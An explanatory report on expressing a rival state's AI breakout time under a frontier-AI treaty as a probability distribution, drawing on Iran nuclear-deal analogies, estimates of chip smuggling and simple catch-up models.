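# Expressing a Rival's AI Breakout Time as a Probability Distribution

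## Breakout time, detection time and what a probability distribution says

Breakout time is the time a state would need to reach a capability that an agreement forbids, counted from the moment it begins to break the agreement. The term comes from nuclear arms control, where negotiators ask how quickly a country with a civilian nuclear programme could produce the material for a bomb. The 2015 deal with Iran aimed to keep that time at a year or more. Researchers have since applied the idea to artificial intelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a ban on training any AI model with more than 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP, the individual arithmetic steps in a computation). Smaller runs, down to 10^22 FLOP,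 would need approval and monitoring. If a party to such a treaty cheated, whether the others could do anything about it would depend largely on the cheater's breakout time.

Outsiders can only estimate a rival's breakout time. They can give a single figure, usually a pessimistic one ("at least 12 months"), or a range with probabilities attached.

### Three intervals and one condition

Breakout time, written B, runs from a party's first serious violation to the forbidden capability. Detection time, D, runs from that same violation to a finding solid enough to act on. A tip from a defector or an odd building in a satellite photograph does not stop this clock if governments would still argue over what it means. Response time, R, runs from the finding to the point at which countermeasures take effect, whether these are sanctions, sabotage or a restart of the other side's own programme. The response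 comes in time only if

D + R < B.

The margin is B − D − R. The response window, B − R, is the time within which somebody must find the violation. Suppose breakout takes 12 months and a response takes four, so the window is eight months. If inspectors need seven months to find the violation, the margin is one month. If they need ten, the countermeasures take effect two months after breakout.

States find violations through verification, which Harack, Trager and colleagues define in *Verification for International AI Governance* as any process by which member states can assess each other's compliance. Finding a violation helps little if other states can't respond in time. According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (2025)*, a paper on chips that enforce treaty rules themselves, an agreement that rests on verification alone becomes unstable and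 dangerous when states believe a short violation could win a decisive advantage before anyone responds.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) formalizes the condition in a model of two countries that pause frontier AI. The follower starts six months behind the leader and cheats. The leader stays paused until it detects the cheating and restarts, or until the agreed pause ends. With Gan's illustrative inputs, the follower needs 12 months to catch up if it cheats on the first day. After a year of honest compliance it would need only 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7, because both countries keep installing chips during the pause. A detection system that takes ten months is therefore fast enough at the start of the agreement but too slow a year later, even though the visible gap between the two countries has not changed.

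Nuclear inspectors use "detection time" differently. In the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) *Safeguards Glossary* (2022), it means the time available for detecting a step towards a bomb. This depends on the path to the bomb, so slow inspectors do not lengthen it. An older rule, which *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes, held that detection time should roughly match the time needed to turn diverted material into bomb components. That rule is an early version of the condition above, but without a separate allowance for the response. Here D always means the time that detection takes.

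### Where the clock starts and where it stops

The same glossary shows how much a breakout time depends on where the count starts and stops. The IAEA's "conversion time" is seven to ten days for a state that starts with plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal, one to three months if the material is in spent fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. These figures assume that the factories exist, the state has tested its processes, and the non-nuclear parts of the bomb are ready. They exclude transport and final assembly. A historian who counted from the political decision to a finished weapon would get a much longer but equally valid time for the same country.

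AI has no agreed convention of this kind. Picture an invented rival whose leaders decide in month 0 to cheat. In month 6 the first chips reach an undeclared building. The first forbidden training run begins in month 12 and passes the treaty's compute limit in month 13. By month 24 the project's AI systems can carry out AI research without human help, and by month 42 the armed forces have something they can use. One history then yields nine breakout times, in months:

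| Clock starts at | Compute limit passed | AI research automated | Usable military advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision to cheat | 13 | 24 | 42 |
| First hidden chip | 7 | 18 | 36 |
| First forbidden training run | 1 | 12 | 30 |

An analyst who answers "one month" and an analyst who answers "three and a half years" may agree about every event in this story.

In real cases, the intervals would be longer or shorter. A rival that first has to build a facility would need more time. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, cites about four months for the fastest frontier data centre so far and 12 months for the fastest planned one at gigawatt scale. Those builders worked in the open, and building in secret would presumably take longer. Scher and colleagues propose a limit of 10^24 FLOP, which a rival could pass in much less than a month. Ten thousand of Nvidia's H100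 chips, each delivering about 4 × 10^14 operations per second (about 40% of its rated speed), would pass it in roughly three days. Analysts often express computing capacity as an equivalent number of these chips, or H100e.

Inspectors can measure a compute limit, but it is a weak end point because, as Scher and colleagues concede, nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous capabilities. Automated AI research is closer to what the treaty's drafters fear, since they think it could lead to substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years. Analysts may disagree about breakout time because they choose different end points within that span. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) treats full automation of coding and superintelligence as separate milestones, and an analyst who means superintelligence will give a longer time than one who means automated coding. Military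 advantage can come later still. In a paper on international security, OpenAI imagines AI that speeds up research on undersea sensing tenfold by 2030, with the resulting capabilities in hand by 2040.

In Gan's model, breakout time depends heavily on what counts as success. Suppose two countries have equal capability and computing power, and both have paused. If success means passing the other side's frozen frontier, breakout time is zero, because any secret progress puts the cheating country ahead. If success means gaining a lead equal to the first 12 months of a full-speed programme, breakout at the start of the pause takes 12 months. For the lagging follower, whether there is a threat at all depends on the definition of success. The follower can pass the leader's frozen frontier after 12 months, but the leader still reaches AI that surpasses human experts in every field first, even if it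 waits out a full 36-month pause.

A rival's current lag is also a separate quantity. Finke puts the American lead over China at around seven months, meaning that Chinese models now match American models of that age. The time China would need to catch up if the United States stopped may differ. In Gan's main case, a follower six months behind takes 12 months to catch up, because it has relied partly on the leader's discoveries and has fewer left to borrow as the gap closes. If the follower instead has as much computing power as the leader and doesn't rely on borrowed ideas, it closes the same six-month gap in 4.4 months.

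Under an agreement that requires parties to declare their chips, the natural starting point is the first hidden chip, because hiding it is the first serious violation. If the agreement limits only training, hiding chips breaks no rule, so the clock starts with the training run. D and B must be measured from the same event under either agreement. In the invented case, a planner who measures breakout from the decision to cheat but detection from the first hidden chip overestimates the time monitors have by six months.

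### Why the length stays uncertain

Analysts who agree on how to define the interval will still not know its length. They cannot locate all of the chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research institute Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owning company. Outsiders also do not know a secret laboratory's research methods, or how much it can borrow from legal laboratories. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a post by a co-author of a proposed US–Chinese slowdown, estimates that a covert project could pick up 7% to 38% of all progress, depending on how openly the legal projects work.

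The speed of AI-assisted research is a third unknown. The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model predicted the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model did, largely because the group assumed that AI would speed up research less before then. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) points out that this speedup is also harder to measure than the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete.

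A rival might also hide its project deliberately. The IAEA lists concealment methods that include false records, dummy fuel assemblies and material borrowed from another site for the length of an inspection. An AI project could keep its buildings small, because Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites reliably find facilities above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100e, but might miss smaller ones. Harack and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to spread the training of a large model over many such sites with little loss. *Additional research for Plan A*, by the team that has modelled covert projects most closely, reports that many team members had different intuitions about such projects and that substantial uncertainty remains.

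### How to read a distribution of breakout times

A probability distribution is a way of writing this ignorance down. It spreads 100% of an analyst's belief over the possible lengths of the interval. The following illustrative distribution is for an invented rival, with the clock running from the first hidden chip to automated AI research:

| Months since the first violation | Chance that the rival has broken out by then |
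|---|---|
| 3 | under 1% |
| 6 | 5% |
| 9 | 15% |
| 12 | 27% |
| 18 | 50% |
| 24 | 67% |
| 36 | 85% |
| 54 | 95% |

Plotting the right-hand column as a line gives the cumulative curve. It starts at zero and never falls, because a rival that has broken out by month 12 has also broken out by month 18. The chance that breakout takes between 12 and 24 months is the 24-month entry minus the 12-month entry, or 67% − 27% = 40%.

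A percentile uses the curve in the other direction, to go from a probability to a time. The 5th percentile here is 6 months, so there is a 5% chance that breakout takes less than 6 months. The 50th percentile, or median, is 18 months, so breakout is as likely to take less than 18 months as more. The 90% range runs from the 5th percentile to the 95th, which is 6 to 54 months. Breakout can fall outside this range, although people easily mistake its ends for limits. The analyst gives a 5% chance to a time shorter than 6 months and another 5% to a time longer than 54 months.

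The range extends from 12 months below the median to 36 months above it, but it is symmetric in ratios, since 6 is a third of 18 and 54 is three times 18. The distribution is lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve (here with a standard deviation of 0.668). This shape suits a quantity that cannot fall below zero but might be very large. The long upper tail raises the mean to 22.5 months, so an official who reports the "expected" breakout time should say whether it is the mean or the median.

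The curve can be used to check the timeliness condition. If detection and response together take 12 months, the table gives a 27% chance that breakout takes less than 12 months and the countermeasures come too late. A single figure of 18 months, the median, would show a six-month margin but not this risk.

These percentages express how strongly an analyst believes something given the evidence, because there is no record of past AI breakouts from which to calculate frequencies. Two analysts with the same evidence may draw different curves, but they must be estimating the same interval. If half of a panel estimates the time to reach the compute limit and the other half estimates the time to gain military advantage, the pooled range will be wide mostly because the question was vague.

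### Whether a rival would try

These percentages describe how long the rival would need if it tried to cheat, not how likely it is to try. Similarly, when IAEA analysts map the routes by which a state could acquire bomb material, they do not judge whether the state intends to take any of them.

Some estimates combine the chance that a rival attempts a breakout with the chance that an attempt succeeds. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* puts the risk that a covert project overtakes the deal, or is on track to and so forces the parties to act, at around 20%. That figure accounts for the chance that neither side attempts a significant project, which the author thinks may be high, so it cannot serve as a point on a breakout curve. In the invented case, a 10% chance of an attempt and a 27% chance that an attempt outruns the response would make a successful breakout about 3% likely. A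 reader who saw only the 3% could not tell whether the rival was unlikely to try or unlikely to succeed.

The two quantities influence each other. A government that thinks it could finish in six months has more reason to try than one that expects to need four years. A government also probably knows its own hidden chips and methods better than outsiders do. So evidence that an attempt is under way is also some evidence that breakout time is short.

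Deterrence can work even when monitoring usually fails to detect cheating in time. In Gan's example, a 32% chance of catching a secret advance in time is just enough to make cheating unattractive to a calculating rival. If the rival cheats anyway, it has a 68% chance of succeeding.

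## What a single worst-case figure means

Officials who plan inspections or defend a treaty usually want a single, pessimistic breakout time. People commonly call this the "worst case", but they use that phrase for three different quantities.

A single worst-case figure can mean the physical minimum, the shortest time the rival's equipment allows. For uranium, an analyst can estimate this from the number of centrifuges and the output of each. An example for AI is the three days a rival with 10,000 hidden H100s would need to pass the compute limit of Scher and colleagues. Nobody can calculate a physical minimum for automated AI research, because nobody knows how much computation or how many new ideas it requires.

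A worst-case figure can also be a low percentile of the distribution. In the illustrative distribution with a median of 18 months, the 1st percentile is just under 4 months, the 5th is 6 months and the 10th is about 7.6 months, so a "worst case" given to an official without a percentile could be any of these.

A worst-case figure can also be the result of a pessimistic scenario. The analyst gives some inputs unfavourable values, leaves the others at ordinary ones and calculates the breakout time. The result has no probability attached. Two figures that matter for AI agreements, the one year of the Iran deal and a four-month period in Finke's paper, came from scenarios.

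### One year in the Iran deal

American negotiators had instructions to push Iran's breakout time to one year and hold it there for a decade or more, according to Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020). Breakout time was measured to the point when Iran would have enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb.

Olli Heinonen, a former IAEA deputy director-general, estimated in the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time* that enriching natural uranium for one bomb takes about 5,000 separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment effort. The deal left Iran with 5,060 centrifuges enriching uranium, all IR-1s, its oldest type. A former American official, defending the one-year figure in Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal*, put the output of each at one unit a year. At that rate, the centrifuges would do 5,000 units of work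 in just under a year. Iran's permitted stock of partly enriched uranium would shorten this rough estimate, and rearranging the machines would lengthen it.

Some of the assumptions behind the official figure were pessimistic, including that Iran would use all the machines and material the deal allowed it and would risk a war for a single bomb. Breakout estimates also usually assume that nothing goes wrong, as Crisis Group's *Missing the point on Iran's nuclear breakout time* (2015) points out. Other assumptions were less pessimistic. *Uranium*, a chapter of a guide to the deal, explains that analysts used the IR-1 centrifuge's observed performance, which was several times below its theoretical capacity, and assumed an arrangement of machines that did not suit weapons-grade enrichment. They also assumed that about 1,000 centrifuges of more advanced types would stay in storage. The Institute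 for Science and International Security's *Iran's Long-Term Centrifuge Enrichment Plan* (2016) says that reinstalling those would cut the 12 months to seven, and that Iran would probably do so.

The one-year figure was therefore neither a physical minimum nor a percentile, although people spoke of it as "at least" a year. Some critics worried about Iran's thousands of stored IR-1 centrifuges. The Brookings author replied that Iran had never installed more than about 6,000 centrifuges in a year, and that inspectors would quickly notice an attempt to install 13,000. The installation rate is a reason to expect a longer breakout time, but the inspectors' alertness affects only how soon the attempt would be detected.

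The figure also left out secret sites. The US government long judged that Iran was more likely to make bomb material in secret than at declared facilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026). The omission matters because, although breakout using only secret sites would take much longer, it would also take longer to detect. Heinonen thought that inspectors would find an open violation within about two weeks, but could need three months or more to confirm a concealed one, because they would have to collect environmental samples, analyse them and repeat the process.

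The shortest breakout time does not always leave the smallest margin. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the response takes six months. If an open dash takes 12 months and inspectors find it after one, the margin is five months. If a secret programme takes 24 months and inspectors find it after 20, the margin is minus two months.

The one-year figure did not include the time needed to turn uranium into a weapon either. Crisis Group estimated that this would take another 6 to 18 months, and the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) warns that ignoring it makes the danger look more immediate than it is. However, the Congressional Research Service reports that American intelligence agencies at the time expected the weapon work to take a year but assumed that Iran could do it alongside the enrichment, in which case a finished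 bomb would also have taken about a year.

### Four months in Finke's paper

Finke asks how much notice a country should have to give before leaving an agreement to limit AI. In Finke's scenario, a country outside the agreement that was far behind has acquired enough chips for a training run at the agreement's limit and is starting to build a data centre for them. The members need to be able to stay ahead of it, so Finke recommends four months' notice, to match the fastest completed data centre build.

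The recommendation follows from the record because a member that gives four months' notice on the day construction starts is free on the day the data centre opens. A longer notice period would leave it bound while the outsider trained its model. Four months is therefore the longest notice the scenario allows, and it leaves the members no time to spot the building site or argue about what it is. The outsider's training run would give them a little time, because it can begin only when the building is ready.

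Finke adds that four months is at the 28th percentile of notice periods in 86 existing international agreements. This does not mean that a rival has a 28% chance of building faster.

The record is almost certainly that of Colossus 1, which Elon Musk's company xAI set up in Memphis in 2024. *xAI's Colossus 2 First Gigawatt Datacenter* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) gives the time as 122 days. xAI had a head start because it moved into a disused appliance factory (Measured AI, *xAI's Colossus Cluster*). The time also depends on the end point. The site came online in July, but Semafor's *Elon Musk's new Memphis data center hits an AI milestone with Nvidia chips* reported only in September that all 100,000 chips were running at once. The record is between four and six months if counted to that moment.

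Most builders are much slower than xAI. Epoch AI allows a typical 150 days between finishing the roof and starting operation, which is longer than xAI's whole project took. The large American sites in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) need between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a gigawatt. The low end was xAI's projection for its next site, Colossus 2.

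Even so, the next builder may beat the four-month record. Whether four months is cautious depends on how large a data centre a cheat or an outsider needs. Colossus 1 opened with the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s, while Epoch AI now puts Colossus 2 at nearly 1.5 million. Finke assumes a treaty limit close to what one American data centre contributes to a current frontier training run. A data centre of that size would probably take longer than four months to build, and the 12 months planned for a gigawatt site is a better comparison. Scher and colleagues propose a limit so low that Colossus 1 could do the forbidden training run in about seven hours. A rival would then need only a far smaller data centre, which it might finish in less than four months.

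### The case for one number

A single figure is easy to negotiate with. Defense One describes how the one-year target let negotiators trade one limit against another, so Iran could keep more uranium if it gave up more centrifuges, as long as the breakout time stayed the same. A State Department official told the Congressional Research Service that the timeline had helped structure the talks on enrichment and sell the deal politically. It also gave Congress something definite to argue about, as supporters praised the 12-month timeline and critics complained that it was too short.

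A single worst-case scenario does have this advantage, but a percentile can have it too. The deal's text limits machines and material without explicitly requiring a one-year breakout time. American officials worked out which limits would produce the year. Negotiators of an AI treaty could likewise work out limits on chips and training runs from a percentile, such as no more than a 5% chance that breakout takes less than 12 months. They would need a model that yields probabilities, which is harder to build than a scenario, but they could then trade limits against each other as they would with a scenario.

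A single figure might also seem harder to quote selectively than a range. Given a range of 6 to 54 months, hawks will quote the 6 and doves the 54. A flat claim of "at least 12 months" might seem easier to test too, since one breakout at ten months would prove it wrong, whereas no single case can refute a 5% chance of breakout within 12 months.

In the Iran debate, however, specific figures rested on vague assumptions. Crisis Group observed that experts, and even the governments negotiating with Iran, arrived at different breakout times from the same data. Before the deal, Heinonen calculated seven to eight months for 6,500 centrifuges and a modest uranium stock, and he asked what inputs Washington had used to get a year. A range can also be specific. In February 2020 the Institute for Science and International Security published an estimate of 3.8 months with a range of 3.1 to 4.6. The range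 was so narrow partly because the calculation started from the machines and uranium that inspectors had reported, so it did not account for possible secret sites.

The argument from deception is more serious. A planner who assumes the fastest possible breakout cannot be fooled by planted evidence that a rival's programme is slow. But even a physical minimum starts from a count of what the rival has, and the rival can falsify the count. Heinonen lists a Russian centrifuge programme that went undetected for years and a North Korean centrifuge plant that surprised outsiders. The Iran figure also relied on how well inspectors had seen the centrifuges perform. The Brookings analysis argued, plausibly, that Iran had little reason to run them slowly because it wanted a large stock of uranium, but this is a judgement about what Iran was likely to do.

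A planner who refused to judge how likely different cases are would have to assume that a rival already had all the hidden chips it needed. Under a low compute limit, the shortest physically possible breakout time would then be a few days or hours, and no inspectorate could act that quickly. Planners choose a longer time because they think the extreme case is too unlikely to plan for. That choice relies on a probability they haven't stated, so nobody else can check it.

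### Possibility and probability

Refusing to weigh likelihoods has a respectable basis in international relations theory. Realists hold that states compete for security and must look after themselves. Stephen Brooks's *Dueling Realisms* (1997) divides realists into two camps. Neorealists, led by Kenneth Waltz, assume that the mere possibility of attack shapes what states do, so a rational state always prepares for the worst. Postclassical realists, as Brooks calls them, assume that states act on the probability of attack and will accept a small risk in return for a large gain elsewhere. Brooks was classifying theories of how states behave, but someone planning a monitoring regime must also choose whether to prepare for the worst case regardless of its probability.

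Brooks finds three reasons for the neorealist view. War can destroy a state, so even a small chance of it calls for great caution. No state can be certain of another's intentions, which may change from one day to the next. And a state can rely only on its own defences for protection. These reasons carry over easily to AI, especially for anyone who thinks that no one could ever catch up with a rival that had superhuman AI.

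Brooks replies that these reasons justify a worst-case view but don't compel anyone to adopt it. Defence is expensive, and a rational government might leave itself slightly exposed to a threat it considers remote in order to save money. A government that considers only whether a threat is possible can't make that trade, because it will pay for precautions however unlikely the danger is. Brooks compares its behaviour to minimax, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst outcome.

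A neorealist could object that the probabilities are guesses. No state has ever broken out of an AI agreement, so "5%" may make a guess look more precise than it is. This is a good objection to a carelessly made distribution, but it gives little reason to prefer a single worst-case scenario, because the pessimistic inputs are guesses too.

The two camps also disagree mainly about whether the other side will attack, which a breakout distribution does not address. A government can agree with Waltz about intentions, assume its rival will cheat at the first opportunity, and still use probabilities to describe how long the cheating would take.

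Part of the appeal of worst cases may be psychological. Brooks cites prospect theory, an account of how people actually make risky choices, which holds that they will pay far more to cut the risk of a catastrophe from 10% to zero than from 20% to 10%. Calling a figure the "worst case" suggests that no risk remains. Unless the figure is a true physical minimum, some risk does remain, and it can be large or tiny depending on how the analyst combined the assumptions.

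### How pessimistic assumptions stack

Take another invented rival, with a median breakout time of 24 months. Three things might make it faster than analysts expect: more hidden chips, better research methods and more help from AI in doing the research. Each has a 5% chance of cutting the time by half or more. A cautious analyst sets all three to this pessimistic value and gets

24 × ½ × ½ × ½ = 3 months.

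If the three factors are independent, setting every input at its own 5th percentile gives a breakout time much more extreme than the 5th percentile of the overall distribution. The chance that all three factors halve the time at once is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 1 in 8,000. Breakout could also take less than three months in other ways, for example if one factor cut the time to a fifth and another halved it, so the full calculation has to cover every combination.

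Treat each factor as a number that multiplies the 24 months, with a lognormal distribution and a median of 1. On a bell curve, the 5th percentile lies 1.645 standard deviations below the middle. A factor with a 5% chance of being ½ or less therefore has a standard deviation, on the log scale, of

ln 2 / 1.645 = 0.421.

When independent factors multiply, their logarithms add, and the standard deviation of the total is the square root of the sum of the squares. For three equal factors this is 0.421 × √3 = 0.730. The 5th percentile of breakout time is then

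24 × e^(−1.645 × 0.730) ≈ 7.2 months.

Three months lies 2.85 standard deviations below the median, at about the 0.2th percentile. An analyst who meant to describe a 1-in-20 risk has instead described a risk of roughly 1 in 450. The error grows with the number of factors. With five such factors, stacking gives about three weeks, while the true 5th percentile is about five months.

All this assumes that the factors are independent, which is doubtful for a secret AI project. A government that is unusually good at hiding chips may also be good at recruiting researchers, and stronger AI assistants may find better research methods. If the factors are perfectly correlated, they all reach their pessimistic values at once, and three months is the correct 5th percentile. If the correlation between each pair is 0.5 on the log scale, the 5th percentile is about 4.4 months.

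Scenarios can err in the other direction as well. An analyst who is pessimistic about only one of the three factors gets 12 months, which sounds cautious next to a median of 24:

| Factors set to their pessimistic value | Breakout time in the scenario | Chance of a shorter time if factors are independent | Chance of a shorter time if they move together perfectly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 months | 50% | 50% |
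| One | 12 months | 17% | 29% |
| Two | 6 months | 3% | 14% |
| Three | 3 months | 0.2% | 5% |

An analyst could present any of the last three rows as the worst case. Across those rows, the risk that the rival is faster than the stated figure ranges from 1 in 450 to more than 1 in 4, and a reader cannot tell which risk applies from the number of months alone.

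## Building a distribution from uncertain inputs

To attach probabilities to a breakout time, an analyst has to give each input a range and work out what the ranges imply together. Setting every input to a pessimistic value gives a breakout time but not its probability. For a secret AI project, the main inputs are how much computing power the rival can hide, how far behind it starts, how fast its researchers work and how much they can borrow from laboratories that operate openly. Researchers have published estimates of all four, some based on court records and others on little more than judgement.

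### Hidden computing power

The best-documented case of computing power that outsiders cannot see is the stock of AI chips smuggled into China despite American export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100e through the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of China's computing power and 3% of the world's. The estimate covers chips inside China and leaves out foreign data centres that Chinese customers rent.

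Epoch AI worked out the total number of smuggled chips in two ways. Every smuggled chip leaves the legal supply chain and reaches a buyer in China, so an analyst can count chips at either point.

The diversion estimate counts chips as they leave. It starts from twelve alleged cases, drawn from indictments and press investigations, that total about 282,000 H100e. Two of the cases account for nine-tenths of that. Epoch AI lowers this total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived. It then raises it to account for undetected smuggling, which gives a median of 530,000 H100e and a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

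Most of that width comes from uncertainty about the share of smuggling that investigators and journalists detect. Epoch AI's median estimate is about 25%, with a 90% range of 10% to 80% in the main text, or 10% to 60% in a footnote. With a median total of 530,000 H100e, a 25% detection rate implies that roughly 130,000 H100e of the alleged chips really reached China. If that 130,000 is held fixed, a detection rate of 10% implies a total of 1.3 million and a rate of 80% implies about 160,000, which covers nearly the whole range.

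Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling. Epoch AI based its figure partly on research on tax evasion, where the rate is about 25%, and corporate fraud, where it is about 33%. It considers these crimes a closer match than drug smuggling because chip smuggling involves financial fraud. It also sets the rate higher than for some other illicit trades because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments. Both points are sensible, but the figure and its range still depend on how closely chip smuggling resembles these crimes.

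The resale estimate counts chips as they change hands in China. Epoch AI multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each one handles. For 2024 it assumes 38 to 150 sellers (a 90% range), each moving 204 to 12,000 chips a year (a 95% range). The geometric midpoints of those ranges are about 75 sellers and 1,600 chips each, or 120,000 chips in total. For 2025 it widens the range of sellers to between 20 and 200, because journalists reported less about them. It also allows for chips that buyers import directly, which it estimates are about 18% of the total. Over both years this gives a median of 700,000 H100e and a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

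The two results overlap a good deal, which is reassuring, but they are not fully independent. Some of the same chips probably appear in both sets of evidence, and both draw on press reports.

Two earlier estimates point the same way. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, cites six news outlets whose reporting implied tens to hundreds of thousands of smuggled chips in 2024. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated for CNAS that the number was about 140,000. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the publication ChinaTalk, extended their estimate through 2025. In H100e, as Epoch AI reports them, the three compare as follows:

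| Estimate | Period | Median | 90% range | Top of range divided by bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 | 46 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | 7 |
| Epoch AI | 2024–2025 | 663,000 | 294,000 to 1.6 million | 5 |

The three estimates in this table are not independent. Zakaria started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI took its method of multiplying sellers by volume from CNAS, so a mistake in the CNAS estimate would affect all three. The teams also disagree about which chips were smuggled, and breakout time depends on those chips' computing power. Epoch AI counts 23% more chips than ChinaTalk but 47% more computing power, because it assumes that more of them were recent models.

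The number of smuggled chips also differs from the number available to a secret government project. Many smuggled chips went to ordinary businesses; one broker ordered 2,400 for a maker of electrical appliances. A government would have to gather these chips, but with a treaty in force it could also divert chips it had bought legally or made at home.

A treaty planner needs to estimate how much AI computing power a rival could have hidden. *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, describes a deal in which the United States and China put their AI chips under mutual inspection. In its research on covert projects, the group gives an 80% range of 0.1% to 1.4% for the share of the world's AI computing power that China could have hidden by the time the deal begins. The scenario has about 200 million H100e in the world at the start of 2029, so the range is 200,000 to 2.8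 million H100e. The branch in which China cheats assumes about 500,000.

Even the top of this range is less than half of the 3% that smuggled chips already make up in Epoch AI's median estimate. The two figures are compatible because the AI Futures Project's range applies only if China starts diverting chips no more than a year before the deal, the United States carries out the group's recommended policies competently, and the diversion leaves no unambiguous evidence. A planner who doubts that the United States would be so competent should raise the top of the range.

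### What became of the range in retelling

Popular accounts of the plan replaced the range with one number. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who helped write parts of the scenario, reports that the AI Futures Project expects to track down 98.5% of existing chips. That would leave 1.5% hidden, which is just above the top of the 80% range. If the chances of falling above and below the range are equal, the group thinks it about 90% likely that China would hide less than this. The post therefore presents a figure near the pessimistic end of the range as the group's estimate.

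A few paragraphs later, the same post describes American officials as confident that at least 98.5% of *China's* chips are under inspection. On Epoch AI's figures, China has roughly 9% of the world's computing power, so 1.5% of the world's chips would be about a sixth of China's, while 1.5% of China's chips would be only 0.14% of the world's, near the optimistic end of the range. China's share may change before any deal begins, but the two readings would still differ greatly. A reader who sees a single figure without a range is unlikely to notice the switch from the world's chips to China's.

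The post says that a project with the hidden 1.5% would need "somewhere north of a decade" to gain a decisive advantage. So a pessimistic input leads to a reassuring estimate, but that estimate depends on how fast the project could do research.

### How fast the research would go

Forecasters disagree widely about this even for laboratories that work in the open. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) gives forecasts from two members of the AI Futures Project of when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median was mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's was mid-2030, even though they work together and use the same data.

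Three months earlier, their medians had been late 2029 and early 2032. Much of the change came from how they interpreted measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR tracks the length of the tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Kokotajlo had thought that this length doubled every 5.5 months and now thought it doubled every four. He had also assumed that AI would need to handle tasks that take a person three working years, at an 80% success rate, before it could replace the engineers. He cut that to one year because a new model had impressed him.

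Simple arithmetic shows how much such adjustments matter. If ten doublings remain, a doubling time of four months instead of 5.5 brings the milestone 15 months closer. Cutting the requirement to a third removes another 1.6 doublings, or about six months. (The group's model is more complicated, because AI speeds up its own development.)

The group had moved its forecasts several years in the other direction only the previous December. When careful forecasters move their medians by 18 months in one quarter, an analyst whose range for research speed spans a few months is probably overconfident. Kokotajlo also mentions that some AI company researchers expect automation sooner than he does and many others expect it later.

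A covert project would have far less computing power than these laboratories, so the analyst has to adjust their pace of research to estimate the project's. The formula for this adjustment affects the estimate as much as the data do. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so a project with four times as many chips works twice as fast. The top of the AI Futures Project's range for hidden computing power is 14 times the bottom, which under Gan's rule becomes a 3.7-fold range in research speed. If speed were directly proportional to computing power, the range would still be 14-fold.

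The rival's starting point is better documented, at least for published models. Recorded Future (2025), a security company, judged in May 2025 that Chinese models were three to six months behind American ones. It used public rankings based on Elo scores, a rating method from chess. Finke's more recent estimate is about seven months. The two estimates may measure the lag differently, so the higher figure does not show that China has fallen further behind. Neither estimate covers models that companies or governments keep private.

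### From a lag to a catch-up time

Gan's model of a leader and a follower converts a lag into a breakout time and is simple enough to work through by hand.

Let G be the gap in capability between the two countries. The leader stops. Each month the follower closes a fixed amount of the gap, a, through its own research, and a fixed share of whatever gap remains, δ, by picking up the leader's ideas. Economists call this borrowing diffusion. The gap therefore shrinks at the rate

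dG/dt = −(a + δG).

If the gap is G₀ when the leader stops, then after t months it is

G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ)e^(−δt) − a/δ.

The follower catches up when G reaches zero. Setting the right-hand side to zero and solving for the time gives

T = ln(1 + u)/δ, where u = δG₀/a.

The ratio u is the follower's progress from borrowing divided by its progress from its own work, at the moment the leader stops. If u is 4, the follower is getting four times as much from borrowing as from its own work.

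Gan starts from the lag to find u. Before the halt, a follower that was keeping pace advanced at a speed of a + δG₀, so its lag, the time it needed to cover the gap G₀ at that speed, was G₀/(a + δG₀) months. For a lag of six months and a catch-up time of 12, the two equations give u = 3.9 and δ of about 13% a month. Borrowing then supplies 80% of the follower's progress at first, but its share shrinks as the gap closes, so catching up takes twice as long as the lag.

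If that ratio of two is right, Recorded Future's lag of three to six months implies a catch-up time of six to 12 months, and Finke's seven months implies 14.

The ratio is the weak point. Gan did not measure it. The 12-month catch-up time is a judgement by the AI Futures Project, which also gives the lag as anything from four to eight months. With a lag of four months, u has to be 15.8 to produce a 12-month catch-up, and borrowing supplies 94% of the follower's initial progress. With eight months u is 1.4 and the share is 58%. An analyst who doesn't know the ratio can put a range on it and see what happens to T, in months:

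| Share of the gap closed by borrowing each month (δ) | u = 1.4 | u = 3.9 | u = 15.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5% | 13.5 | 24.4 | 43.4 |
| 13% | 6.7 | 12.2 | 21.7 |
| 26% | 3.4 | 6.1 | 10.9 |

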